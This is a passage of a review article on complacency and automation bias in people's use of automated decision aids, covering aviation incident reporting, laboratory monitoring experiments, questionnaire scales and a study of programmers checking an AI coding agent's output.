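# Complacency in the use of automated decision aids

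## What is complacency toward a decision aid?

Complacency toward a decision aid occurs when a person assumes that a system that is usually right is working properly, and watches it or verifies its output less than some stated standard requires. Research on the subject grew out of aviation safety work in the 1970s. It now applies to anyone who reads X-rays with a computer's help, supervises an industrial plant or asks a language model for advice.

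*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an example from a laboratory experiment. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated aviation monitoring task, with a computer aid and a set of other instruments. They told the students that the other instruments were completely reliable but the aid was not. When the aid was wrong and the instruments contradicted it, many students followed the aid anyway. Students with the aid were more likely to make errors than students who did the same task without one.

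### Alerts, recommendations and two kinds of error

A decision aid is a system that alerts a person to something, or recommends a judgement or an action, and leaves the decision to the person. Decision aids include spell-checkers, collision warnings and the alarm filters in industrial control rooms. An alert only directs the person's attention. For example, computer-aided detection for breast screening is designed only to mark areas on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and the clinician who reads the image decides whether a marked area looks like cancer and whether to call the patient back. A recommendation proposes a judgement, such as a diagnosis, or an action, such as a manoeuvre.

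Some aids do both at once. The ground proximity warning system, designed to keep aircraft from flying into terrain, tells the pilot to pull up. In July 1976 an airline captain whose flaps had stuck on the approach to San Francisco deliberately steepened the descent, set off the warning and landed anyway. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) printed the captain's account in full. The captain complained that the same command covered a high sink rate, a wrong flap or landing-gear setting and rising ground, so the pilot had to guess which had triggered it. Pilots have only a few seconds to verify such a warning, which is hard to do when it gives no reason.

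Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid's output is correct. This single figure can mislead because an aid can either miss a problem or raise a false alarm. If ten cases in a thousand contain a problem, an aid that never raises an alarm is right 99 percent of the time but misses all ten. Making an aid more sensitive usually increases false alarms as well as detections, as Alberdi and colleagues point out, and every false alarm takes up some of the user's time.

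The aid's errors lead to the user's errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as Skitka's students did. The researcher Joachim Meyer calls the habits behind these errors "compliance" (acting when the aid gives a warning) and "reliance" (taking no action when the aid indicates that all is well). Most other authors use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on an aid.

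### From incident reports to a definition

In November 1973, a small group of pilots, flight surgeons, psychologists and engineers began meeting under NASA's Ames Research Center to discuss why well-trained crews make errors. Safety workers had long known that a finding of "pilot error" does not explain why the pilot erred. The group's working paper, *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations* (Barnhart, Billings and colleagues, 1975), proposed coding each incident by the kind of behaviour that went wrong, such as monitoring, and by the factors present at the time. A factor was "enabling" if the incident probably would not have happened without it, and "associated" if it was relevant but not essential. The group admitted that sorting factors this way took judgement, and warned that such data could show a factor and an error occurring together but could not prove that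 one had caused the other.

NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration. The system took voluntary reports from anyone in aviation and removed the names. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, about 62 percent of them from pilots and other aircrew. Billings and colleagues already listed automation among the less obvious problems in the reports, and picked out warning and alerting functions for further study.

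The reporting system's definition of complacency became the standard one. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes it as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of ...". Later authors usually date it to 1976 and cite the first quarterly report, although the sentence does not appear there. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, still repeated it almost word for word.

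The definition is hard to apply because it combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a lapse in behaviour (non-vigilance), a belief about the system, and a judgement that the belief was unjustified. Someone coding a written report after the event might find evidence of the lapse, but would mostly have to guess at the feeling and the belief.

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, questioned the term in the title of a 1981 talk, "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" He called for experiments on the subject. *Only the Paranoid Survive*, an article in the trade magazine AviationPros, credits the same talk with a "complacency paradox", in which complacency comes from "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. *Complacency*, a page by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, gives a longer version of the passage, in which complacency makes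 crews hurry through checklists, watch instruments poorly, take shortcuts and use poor judgement. A term this broad excludes very little, and if good training is one of the causes, it is hard to see what a safety manager should do about complacency.

Later definitions differ. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) includes the cause in its definition, describing a complacent pilot as one who trusts the automation excessively, over-relies on it, and subsequently fails to be vigilant. SKYbrary's aviation safety reference page *Complacency* defines it as self-satisfaction with one's own performance, coupled with unawareness of danger, so it need not involve a machine. In an influential 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley preferred the word "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, and treated monitoring failures as one possible result. They used "disuse" for the neglect of automation, which false alarms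 commonly cause. A pilot could meet one definition of complacency but not another. An anxious pilot who has a low opinion of their own flying, and so leaves the autopilot unwatched, is complacent by the Foundation's definition but not by SKYbrary's.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey looked for common ground. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they found three features in most definitions: a human monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and performance suffers in a way that others can observe. The usual sign of the damage is a fault that the person misses or notices late. Self-satisfaction has dropped out. What remains is behaviour, which an experimenter can measure, provided that someone has said what the standard is. (How much checking a sensible person would do, the normative level of checking, is a substantial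 question of its own.)

### The circularity problem

The requirement that performance must suffer can make explanations circular. If an investigator concludes that an operator was complacent only because the operator missed a fault, complacency cannot then explain the miss. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, makes this criticism of Parasuraman and Manzey's own model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on). He takes the point from John Flach, who warned of this circularity in 1995.

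In an earlier paper, *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader complaint about "folk models", with complacency as their main example. A folk model, they argued, replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into smaller, measurable parts. They added that such models cannot be falsified and are easily applied to situations they were never meant to describe. Neville Moray, as Alberdi and colleagues report, objected that claiming automation fosters complacency suggests the operator is at fault, when the trouble often lies in the design of the tool.

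These criticisms are valid for many accident reports but weaker against studies that measure checking directly. An experimenter can count how often a person looks at a gauge or opens the raw data, and compare the count with a standard set beforehand. Complacency is then measured separately from missed faults, so the experimenter can test whether complacency leads to missed faults.

It is better to define complacency by how a person checks the aid's recommendations, and to establish separately whether any harm resulted. For example, an office might require its clerks to verify one in five of an aid's recommendations, chosen at random. A clerk who does exactly this is not complacent by the office's standard, but will let through, on average, four of every five errors the aid makes. A second clerk verifies nothing during a month when the aid happens to make no errors, and is complacent despite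 a perfect record. If complacency required visible damage, the second clerk would become complacent only on the day the aid went wrong, even though their behaviour had not changed.

Incident data give another reason not to infer complacency from a miss. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley reviewed 143 incidents from the NASA reporting system, dated 1986 to 1992, and sorted the errors in crews' awareness of their situation. Failure to monitor was the largest group, according to Gawron. Jones and Endsley most often attributed it to distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and smaller category. Their sorting depended on judgement, as Barnhart's group had said all such coding must, but it shows that a miss in an incident report can have several explanations.

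Questionnaires can also avoid this circularity, because they measure the person before anything goes wrong. In the early 1990s, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman published a 20-item scale that measures complacency potential, a person's readiness to pay less attention to an aid. People act on this readiness only under certain conditions. Respondents rate their agreement with a series of statements, including one about saving time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. The researchers gave the scale to 139 undergraduates and then to another 175, with similar results.

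In a later study of 40 undergraduates by Prinzel and colleagues, those who scored high on complacency potential did worse at monitoring an automated system for failures. They also did worse at a manual tracking task, which involved no automation. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so the two measures share about half their variance. The scale may therefore measure general absent-mindedness as much as any attitude to machines.

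### Automation bias, trust and the inability to judge

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Automation bias can still occur without complacency, because a person may look at all the evidence and give the aid too much weight. For example, under the procedure for one breast screening detection tool, readers who had decided to recall a patient were not supposed to reverse that decision after seeing the computer's marks. A reader who studies the whole image, decides to recall, and then changes the decision after seeing no mark on the suspicious area has searched fully but given the aid too much weight. A reader who examines only the marked areas has failed to check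 the rest of the image.

The students who made errors in Skitka's study may never have looked at the instruments, or they may have looked and sided with the computer. Skitka and colleagues attributed the errors, especially the omissions, to complacency or reduced vigilance, but an error count alone cannot show whether the students checked the instruments.

Trust is an attitude, while complacency is something a person does or fails to do. The two often go together. For example, people's ratings of their trust in a tool predict well how often they will use it. But Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias effects among mammogram readers that could coexist with the readers' reported mistrust of the tool. They suggest several ways such errors could arise without trust. One is that a sensitive aid produces many false prompts. Readers spend time working out why each one is there, and under time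 pressure they may not finish searching the rest of the image, so the aid can make their search worse even when they don't follow its advice.

A person may also be unable to tell that the aid is wrong. On 16 May 1976, the radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control center failed for five minutes, and so did the indicator meant to alert controllers to a frozen display. Billings and colleagues report that the screens still looked normal, so a controller may have had little reason to doubt them. A year earlier, Barnhart and colleagues had noted that crews cannot always verify the information a faulty system gives them. A user who has the raw data but lacks the skill to interpret it cannot verify the aid's output either. More checking would not help people in these situations, and it would be odd to call them complacent.

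Operators are sometimes required to act on an aid's advice without checking it. Airlines' collision avoidance system, TCAS, warns pilots of other aircraft nearby, and pilots are strictly instructed to treat every message as genuine and respond at once. A pilot who obeys a false TCAS warning therefore makes a commission error by following the rules.

Researchers disagree about whether complacency has to be unintentional. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argue that operators often know an aid is unreliable and choose to depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other work. Yetgin, Jensen and Shaft (2015), in *Complacency and Intentionality in IT Use and Continuance*, conclude from eye-tracking data that the use of a decision aid is less intentional than most theories suppose. Deliberate reliance is a conscious choice to accept an aid's output with little or no checking. A person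 who makes that choice knowing that the aid sometimes fails has made no unjustified assumption about it, so they are hardly complacent under the reporting system's old definition, though they may well be under a definition that considers only how much they check.

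## Under what conditions do users monitor an aid less?

People monitor an aid less when other work competes for their attention and when the aid has performed at the same level for some time. The first experimental evidence for this came in 1993, twelve years after Wiener called for experiments. Researchers have since varied the aid, the task and the users. The effect of competing work is well supported, but it is less clear how much expertise and the aid's share of the job matter.

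### Competing tasks and steady reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation that ran on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each participant spent four 30-minute sessions tracking a moving target by hand, managing the aircraft's fuel by hand and watching the engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. An automated system did most of the gauge monitoring, and participants had to respond only when it missed a malfunction.

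The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the monitor caught. For some participants, the share stayed constant at either 14 or 9 in every 16. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose monitor was constant detected 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor varied detected 82 percent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

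Steady performance seems to have reduced participants' checking even when the monitor was unreliable. The constant condition included the poor monitor as well as the good one, and the poor one missed seven malfunctions in 16, which gave users plenty of evidence that it was fallible. Participants may have checked less because nothing prompted them to revise the opinion of the monitor that they had formed early on.

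In another part of the study, participants had only the engine gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether the monitor's reliability was constant. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the failures were hard to see.

Four years earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration had published a study that tested for complacency and found none. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each aircraft labeled with its altitude and speed. The hardest task was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs. It caught 22 of the 24, missing one in the first half-hour and another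 near the end.

Students with an aid detected 35 of the 40 events that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without an aid detected 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to grow dependent on the aid and miss more of these events. The aided students did take longer to notice the aid's first miss, averaging 28.2 seconds against 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. At the second miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

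Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their instructions had kept the students alert. They had told the aided group that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of the task. This may have helped, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

The lack of a competing task is a better explanation. The students also had to look for a row of Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude, but scanning for Xs meant looking at the altitudes, which they needed to check for conflicts anyway. Each conflict stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds, so a student who scanned the screen half as often as before might still have caught it. Monitoring could therefore have fallen moderately without lowering the detection rate, and the slow response to the first miss suggests that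 it did.

The two experiments differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of competing work. The single-task condition of 1993 is much better evidence, because the gauges and the automated monitor stayed the same.

Workload also affects whether people use automation. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a drifting marker. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. About 35 percent of the students used it under normal conditions and 50 percent under high workload. Using a system is different from failing to monitor it, but a person who hands over a task because they are busy will also have little time to check the result.

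### Level of reliability and position of the display

People generally monitor a more reliable aid less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies that found this. It also describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole monitoring task by hand, so even an aid that is often wrong can reduce monitoring. According to the paper, complacency is more likely when nobody has explained to users why the aid behaves as it does.

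Bailey and Scerbo (2007) examined system reliability, monitoring difficulty and the user's trust together in two studies. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, and participants who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less well.

Laboratory aids are much less reliable than many of the systems they represent. If an aid fails once in ten thousand cases, an experimenter would need thousands of trials to observe a single failure, so most experiments use aids that fail every few minutes. Thackray and Touchstone warned that their results could not show what would happen with future air traffic control systems, whose failures would be extremely rare, and thought that finding out might require long field studies. If higher reliability reduces monitoring, laboratory experiments may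 underestimate how much monitoring declines in practice. But professionals could be more careful than students at a simulator because their mistakes have real consequences.

Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen does not appear to eliminate complacency. In the early experiments, the automated task was at the edge of the display and the manual tasks were in the middle, so participants might have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (1997) by putting the automated task in the centre. Merritt and colleagues report that neither this nor another attempt to do the same eliminated complacency.

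A related experiment, *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation*, tested eleven qualified pilots. Its authors automated a target-finding task and moved its display nearer to, or further from, a system-monitoring display with a similar function. They expected the nearer position to improve performance and reduce workload, but the results did not confirm this. Eleven pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the results fit the view that people neglect an automated task because they give priority to their other work. (The next section covers the studies that recorded where people looked.)

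### Single failures and the first-failure effect

Participants in the 1993 study encountered repeated failures. To come closer to real conditions, Molloy and Parasuraman, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Some participants did a simple monitoring task, some did a complex one, and others did the complex task alongside further tasks. In the simple and multiple-task conditions, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Participants who did only the complex task detected it equally well in both periods.

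The decline in the multiple-task condition fits the 1993 result. Participants doing the simple task had no competing work, so their decline needs a different explanation. It resembles the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection when people watch for rare events over a long period. Monitoring can therefore decline when people have too much or too little to do. A complex task done alone may have been demanding enough to hold attention without dividing it.

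A fall in detection over time is hard to interpret unless the experiment includes people who work without an aid. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, the unaided students took an average of 19.8 seconds to find a pair of aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Complacency about an aid can't explain this slowdown, because these students didn't have one. If the researchers had tested only the aided group, they might have mistaken ordinary fatigue for complacency.

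The first-failure effect is the finding that people miss an aid's first error more often than later ones. It is plausible because a person who has never seen the aid fail has less reason to expect an error. But researchers have not always replicated the effect, and whether they find it can depend on what they measure. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, every aided student caught the aid's first miss, and all five of the group's failures to detect came at the second, which is the reverse of a first-failure effect. Fatigue is the likely reason, because all four of the unaided group's failures also came in the final half-hour. The response times are more consistent with the effect, since aided students were about 14 seconds slower than unaided students at the first miss and only about two seconds slower at the second.

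The design of an experiment can also create a first-failure effect, because an aid's first error usually follows a longer run of correct outputs than its later errors do. If people miss the first error more often, the cause could be its novelty or the length of the run before it. An experimenter could separate the two by placing a second error after an equally long run. People should catch the second error more often than the first if novelty matters, but miss both about equally often if the length of the run matters. In the latter case, a single demonstration that the aid can fail would do little to improve monitoring in the long term.

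### Degree of automation

Aids also differ in how much of the work they do. The usual scheme divides work into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. An alarm that signals low pressure has a low degree of automation, while a system that diagnoses a leak, chooses a repair and carries it out once the operator agrees has a much higher one.

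Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments. They found that as the degree of automation rises, performance improves and workload falls as long as the system works. When it fails, people with more automation cope worse and understand the situation less well. These problems were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

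This trade-off is relevant to complacency but is not a direct measure of monitoring. A person may respond badly to a failure because they were not watching, no longer understand the state of the system, or have lost the skill to do the job by hand, which more frequent checks would not restore.

An experiment in Berlin measured how thoroughly 32 engineering students checked an aid's diagnoses while supervising a simulated life-support system and repairing its faults. For half of them, the aid diagnosed each fault and left the repair to the student. For the other half, it also carried out the repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The two groups checked the diagnoses about equally thoroughly, and were about equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when the aid finally gave one. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, but the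 extra automation did not produce a large drop in checking.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex workplaces from such data. Replying to the automation researcher David Kaber, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather study complex work directly and derive design principles from what they observe. Taken strictly, their argument would also limit what the 1993 experiment can show about a control room. The argument seems too strong for a finding as basic as the effect of competing tasks, but it is a good reason not to expect the same percentages there.

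### Expertise, practice and lack of sleep

Most participants in these experiments were students with no experience of the job. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The students in Riley's sorting experiment did not use the automation any less after it failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third of them continued to use the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

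Participants in this research usually get very little practice by professional standards. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared 30 and 60 minutes of training in a study of 120 people who were not pilots. Practice of this kind teaches people to operate the aid, and if the aid works throughout, it may also teach them that checking is unnecessary. A later section covers the different case of training in which people experience the aid's failures. This research provides little evidence about how monitoring changes over years of using the same system at work.

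Students in the Berlin experiment checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly when they were short of sleep. Each student worked one session by day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent by day, and they spent about three seconds longer on each one. This was surprising because earlier research on fatigue suggested that tired people save effort by gathering less information, which might make them rely more on an aid.

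The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, after 36 correct ones. Seven of the 16 students who encountered this error during the day followed the wrong advice, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night. All the students had been explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses before ordering a repair, which is another sign that such warnings achieve little.

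The researchers suggested that the tired students knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. As a result, the students rated their effort higher at night and were slower at a secondary task, clicking on an icon to confirm a communication link. The experiment doesn't show that fatigue makes operators safer, because the workload was fairly low, which left the students some capacity to spare, and they had to stay careful for only a few hours. A tired nurse with several patients may not have a less important task to neglect.

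### Questionnaires for complacency potential

People working with the same aid under the same conditions still differ in how much they monitor it. In Prinzel's study, people who scored high on Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's 1993 complacency-potential scale monitored worse, but the evidence that the scale measures a distinct trait has weakened since then.

Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 items they could obtain from the scale to 475 online workers. Singh and colleagues had sorted the items into four groups, which they called confidence, reliance, trust and safety. The answers in the new sample fit neither this structure nor a single overall factor. Within three of the four groups, answers to different items were only weakly consistent with one another. This may be partly because the questions were old, as some referred to video recorders and library card catalogues. The original sample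 was also small for this type of analysis.

A more basic problem was that many of the questions were about whether machines are reliable or useful, and a person can think highly of a machine and still watch it closely. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items that mention no particular technology. In many of them, respondents have to imagine being busy. The answers formed two scales. One measures willingness to use automation to reduce one's workload, and the other measures attitudes to monitoring, with items such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." The two scales were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14, so willingness to use automation is evidently a poor predictor of wanting to leave it unwatched.

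Merritt and colleagues tested whether the scales predicted how often the same people said they would monitor automation in imaginary situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. People who thought monitoring less necessary tended to expect to do less of it. Scores on the monitoring scale correlated at −0.38 with the answers, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation between people. The correlation for the 1993 scale was only −0.08.

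Even the better result is weak evidence about behaviour, because the respondents were predicting their own conduct and the two sets of questions were very similar. Someone who has just agreed that automation needs little attention is likely to say, a few minutes later, that they would give it little. Merritt and colleagues acknowledged that real behaviour may differ, and recommended tests with eye tracking or measures of how quickly people notice failures. The evidence is far from enough to justify using either scale to select operators.

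### Current AI assistants

Researchers can use AI coding agents to test whether the same conditions matter with newer systems. A coding agent writes programs and edits files from instructions in ordinary language, and the user decides whether to accept the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with such an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained an error but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

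Participants found and fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. They were doing one task at a time, the condition in which participants in the 1993 study caught nearly every failure. Evidently, people can miss an AI system's errors even without a competing task.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to verify the code beyond the required check, but often what they did could not have exposed the error. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task required a program to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have been sensible but would not have exposed this error. In five cases, participants produced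 output that exposed the error but did not realise what it meant.

Skill matters more for checking a program than for reading an engine gauge, because anyone can see that a needle is out of place, but a person checking a program must first work out what might be wrong with it. The six beginners found 17 percent of the hidden errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but the pattern differs from the aviation research, in which expertise gave little protection. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success in finding the errors.

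The study also provides tentative evidence that a single success is enough to undo the effect of a failure. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, the second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across the whole study, participants did no better on hidden errors after a visible failure than before one (40 and 39 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

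The experiment did not vary workload. In interviews with 12 other regular users of AI, some said they checked less when they were in a hurry, and one said they started handing work over after seeing that the system was doing a good job. These accounts agree with the older research, but they are recollections and cannot show how much difference time pressure makes.

The agent in the experiment was also unusually bad. It produced faulty code in four of the six tasks, so participants had little chance to get used to an aid that is usually right. The study had no group who wrote the programs without help, so it cannot show whether the agent made people worse at finding errors. An experiment closer to the 1993 one would give programmers an agent that succeeds dozens of times before it fails, and would compare programmers who have other work to do with those who do not.

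## What happens to a user's attention when an aid is usually right?

Users of a reliable aid may look at the underlying information less often, or they may keep looking but take in less of what they see. Experimenters have found both, along with the occasional user who saw that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. The remedy depends on which has happened. A rule that users must open the raw data before accepting a recommendation could help people who have stopped looking, but it would do little for people who look without noticing.

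### The integrated model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined research on complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. The model begins with complacency potential, which depends on the person, including their attitude to technology, and on how reliable and consistent the aid is. This potential leads to complacent behavior mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention.

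When an aid is usually right, users give less attention to it and to the information it uses. They may consult fewer readings, or consult the same readings less carefully, so their knowledge of the situation becomes incomplete or out of date. This has no visible effect as long as the aid is right. If the aid fails to raise an alarm, they may miss the problem (an omission error), and if it makes a wrong recommendation, they may follow it (a commission error).

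Suppose a plant operator has an aid that diagnoses faults in a cooling system, and must also answer a telephone. After weeks of correct diagnoses, the operator stops checking the pressure readings before ordering a repair. The repairs still work because the diagnoses are correct. Then the aid mistakes a broken sensor for a leak, and the operator orders the wrong repair. The operator had stopped checking weeks earlier, but nobody would have known if the aid had not failed.

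Dekker's complaint about circularity is most relevant to the middle of this model. To answer it, researchers have to measure awareness separately from errors. Manzey's group later did this by stopping a simulation and asking the user what the gauges showed.

The model also contains two feedback loops that describe how attention changes with experience. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) explains them in detail. In one loop, correct advice increases the user's trust, and the user puts less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to check even less. Luedtke and Moebus call a similar process "learned carelessness". In the other loop, the user notices that the aid has failed, trusts it less and goes back to checking.

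When an aid is reliable, a user can be careless for a long time without consequences. If an aid is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent of one another, a user who accepts 50 recommendations without checking has about a 60 percent chance of encountering no errors. An error can prompt the user to start checking again only if the user notices it, which is less likely once the user has stopped checking. Whether users correct their behavior therefore depends heavily on how soon the consequences become obvious. An operator who orders the wrong repair may find out within minutes because the machine still does not work, while a doctor who wrongly accepts an aid's reading of a scan may not find out for years.

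### A network that learns not to respond

Ten years before the review, Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky showed that simple learning could produce several of the known effects. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes their computer simulation of an operator, a network of simple units in which training strengthens or weakens the connections. When the simulated operator does a task by hand, the network learns to link each signal with a response. When automation takes over, the signals still appear but the operator doesn't need to respond, so the network learns to do nothing. This habit persists when the automation fails and the operator must respond again.

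The model reproduced four experimental findings: the basic decline in monitoring, the effect of constant or varying reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator. The last finding fits the explanation well, because the network can relearn the response during a period of manual work.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model describes the stages that lead to an error but gives less detail on how experience changes a person's behaviour from moment to moment. Farrell and Lewandowsky's connectionist model supplies a mechanism for this. The network's monitoring declines even though it has no opinion about the aid and no wish to save effort, and human monitoring could decline in the same way. However, researchers already knew the four findings when Farrell and Lewandowsky built the model, and a model of people who deliberately check less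 to save effort might reproduce them equally well. The connectionist model also covers only whether an operator responds to a signal, whereas verifying a diagnosis requires a person to decide which readings to consult, consult them and compare them with the aid's diagnosis.

### Measuring verification by mouse clicks

Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied verification with the same simulated spacecraft life-support system that the sleep-deprived students used. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Occasionally a valve, sensor or other part breaks. A warning light comes on, the aid displays a diagnosis, and the user orders a repair, which takes a minute. If the repair is the wrong one, the light stays red and the user has to control the affected part of the system by hand until they order the right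 one. Users also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon whenever it appears, so they always have competing work.

The simulation hides its tank levels, flow rates and history graphs until the user clicks on them. Each then stays visible for ten seconds. A log of the clicks therefore shows which readings a user opened before ordering a repair. Every type of fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out beforehand which readings a user needed in order to confirm or refute a diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. For the most complex faults, the user had to open two readings and then make two adjustments to the system, because two possible faults looked alike until the user tried something. The researchers scored each user by the share of these steps that the user completed. (A later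 section discusses whether complete checking is the right standard.)

In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the effect of warnings with that of experiencing an aid's errors. They warned everyone that the aid might fail, but only some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of all participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. Those who did had generally been accepting diagnoses without checking them properly. Few participants who opened all the necessary readings made the error.

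Wrong diagnoses did not make people more careful in every way. Those who had experienced them opened no more readings than the others while the aid reported that all was well, although an aid that misdiagnoses faults might also overlook them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the reverse case in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). In training, the aid overlooked two of ten faults for half the participants, while the other half only received a warning. All participants then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that overlooked two more faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

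Participants who had experienced the aid missing faults clicked on readings about 19 times a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 times a minute for those who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 percent of the first group missed it too, compared with 80 percent of the warned group. At the second missed fault, the figures were 18 and 22 percent, presumably because the warned group had by then also experienced the aid missing a fault. But both groups opened only about 60 percent of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnoses, and 74 percent of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end.

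Seeing an aid fail therefore seems to make people more careful only about the function that failed. People who have seen an aid miss faults start to look for faults themselves, but they do not start to doubt its diagnoses. This is reasonable if the two functions fail independently. But if one bad sensor made the aid both miss faults and misdiagnose them, these users would still trust the wrong diagnoses.

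Participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 49 percent of the relevant readings during its first nine diagnoses, all of which were correct. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent. But Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in monitoring between people who caught the first fault the aid overlooked and people who missed it. With only 23 participants in the analysis, they could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Some people may also have opened the right readings without noticing that anything was wrong.

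### Users who opened every reading

A larger experiment gave reason to take this second possibility seriously. Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second group's aid diagnosed faults, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student agreed. All three aided groups received the same 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, followed by the same wrong one.

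When the aids were right, students who used them ordered the correct repair at the first attempt almost every time, compared with about 91 percent of the time for students without an aid. Students with the most automated aid also got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time as soon as they started using the aid, which suggests that they put some of the attention they saved into their other work.

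When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially difficult. The aided students also still knew how to diagnose faults. When they went back to working by hand after the wrong diagnosis, they were about as accurate as they had been at the beginning of the day.

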